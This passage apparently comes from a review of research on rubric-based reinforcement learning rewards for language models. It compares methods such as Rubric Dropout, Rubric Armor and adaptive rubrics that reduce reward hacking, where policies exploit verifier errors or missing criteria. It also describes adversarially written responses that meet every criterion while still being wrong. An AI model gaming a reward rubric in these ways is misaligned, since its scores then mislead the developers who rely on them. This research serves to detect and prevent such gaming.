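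| Medical reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

This partly tests the cause that Mahmoud and colleagues left open. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way the criteria combine is one cause of the loss. Limiting length recovered almost nothing. Most of the loss remained under every method, and missing criteria may well account for some of it. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered there too.

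The single-rating version is the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, and in medicine it did as well as ProRubric without grouping the criteria. Partial credit within ProRubric's groups also worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The benefit seems to come from not rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from the all-or-nothing rule.

Grouping happens once, before training, and the researchers did not measure the cost of running the verifier. A possible drawback is that the verifier must judge several requirements at once, and one of its most common mistakes is already accepting compound criteria that are only partly met. In medicine, the simpler method of fine-tuning on example responses from the same dataset, with no reward, also did well. It brought appropriateness to 66.3 and gave coverage similar to ProRubric's, but lowered the score on medical exam questions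 by 5.7 points.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. For instance, a policy that has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary then earns credit for good organisation only some of the time. Each step uses the same reduced rubric to score all responses to a prompt, so their rewards remain comparable.

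Researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to grade responses to new prompts. Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropout needs no extra verifier calls or new criteria. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7%, below the 28.2% without dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

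Dropout mainly slows the decline after a policy's best point. Without it, the medical and science policies peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, higher than the late averages with dropout. A developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there would do better than one who used dropout and kept training. Recognising the peak requires an expensive second judge or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found.

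Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens ordinary dropout. If three criteria all require clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being removed independently, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout removes similar criteria together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across six comparisons. It requires sorting the criteria by similarity once.

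Most of these results come from single runs. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter medical model, which scored 23.2% without dropout. With half the criteria dropped, one run scored 26.2%, the largest gain in medicine, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1%. The 7-point gain in science is too large to be explained by a difference of that size between runs. Dropout also can't add a penalty that the rubric never had, and the stronger judge graded against rubrics too, so the experiment is better evidence about verifier errors than about missing criteria.

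### Changing the criteria themselves

Developers can look for missing criteria before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model tries to write a bad response that meets every criterion, and a second confirms that the response is bad. A third revises the rubric to catch the fault. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the third model revises the rubric.

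Repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time on average over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the rubrics before repair and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out the bad responses. The number of criteria per rubric hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark), so the repairs seem mostly to have sharpened existing criteria.

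Three policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 30.2% for unrepaired rubrics. Since the adjustment removes the advantage of long answers, padding is unlikely to explain the gain. Repairing each rubric takes up to seven rounds of calls to several models, but developers only have to do this once. The same underlying model acts as the attacker, the judge and the repairer, so a fault it can't detect will survive every round.

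Other faults in a rubric appear only during training, so *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria as training proceeds. The model o3-mini makes eight pairwise comparisons of responses and writes new criteria from the differences. Policies trained this way scored higher than ones trained on fixed human-written rubrics or on a judge's overall rating, on both a general and an expert dataset. The method requires extra model calls throughout training. The test rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so the higher scores didn't come simply from meeting them. Higher rubric scores may still not mean better responses, since Mahmoud and colleagues' policy also scored higher on rubrics while judges without a rubric thought it had become worse.

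Fan and Yoon revise criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. Their method raises the weight of the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often, without letting a minor criterion outweigh an essential one. It also rewrites vague criteria, and keeps a new wording only if it makes the verifier agree more closely with a panel of reference judges. To prevent credit for missing content, the verifier gives each criterion separate scores for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts.

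On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions with fixed answers, three policies trained with the full method scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points higher than with ordinary GRPO and an unchanging judge. They gained 2.5 to 3.2 points on the accuracy criteria of the hard part of HealthBench. Better training algorithms achieved much of this improvement without adapting the rubric. For the policy with the 20.4-point gain, a variant called Dr. GRPO scored 70.8% on PubMedQA, compared with 72.0% for the full method and 51.6% for ordinary GRPO. The full method is also the most elaborate of these remedies, with three scores per criterion, a second model that answers questions from each response, and a round of revision after every stage of training.

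The revised rubrics helped little on their own. When Fan and Yoon trained a new 4-billion-parameter policy on the final rubric from the start, its accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench rose only from 8.8% to 9.0%, compared with 13.0% for the full method and 10.6% for ordinary GRPO. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they match the errors the policy is making at the time, although each figure comes from a single run.
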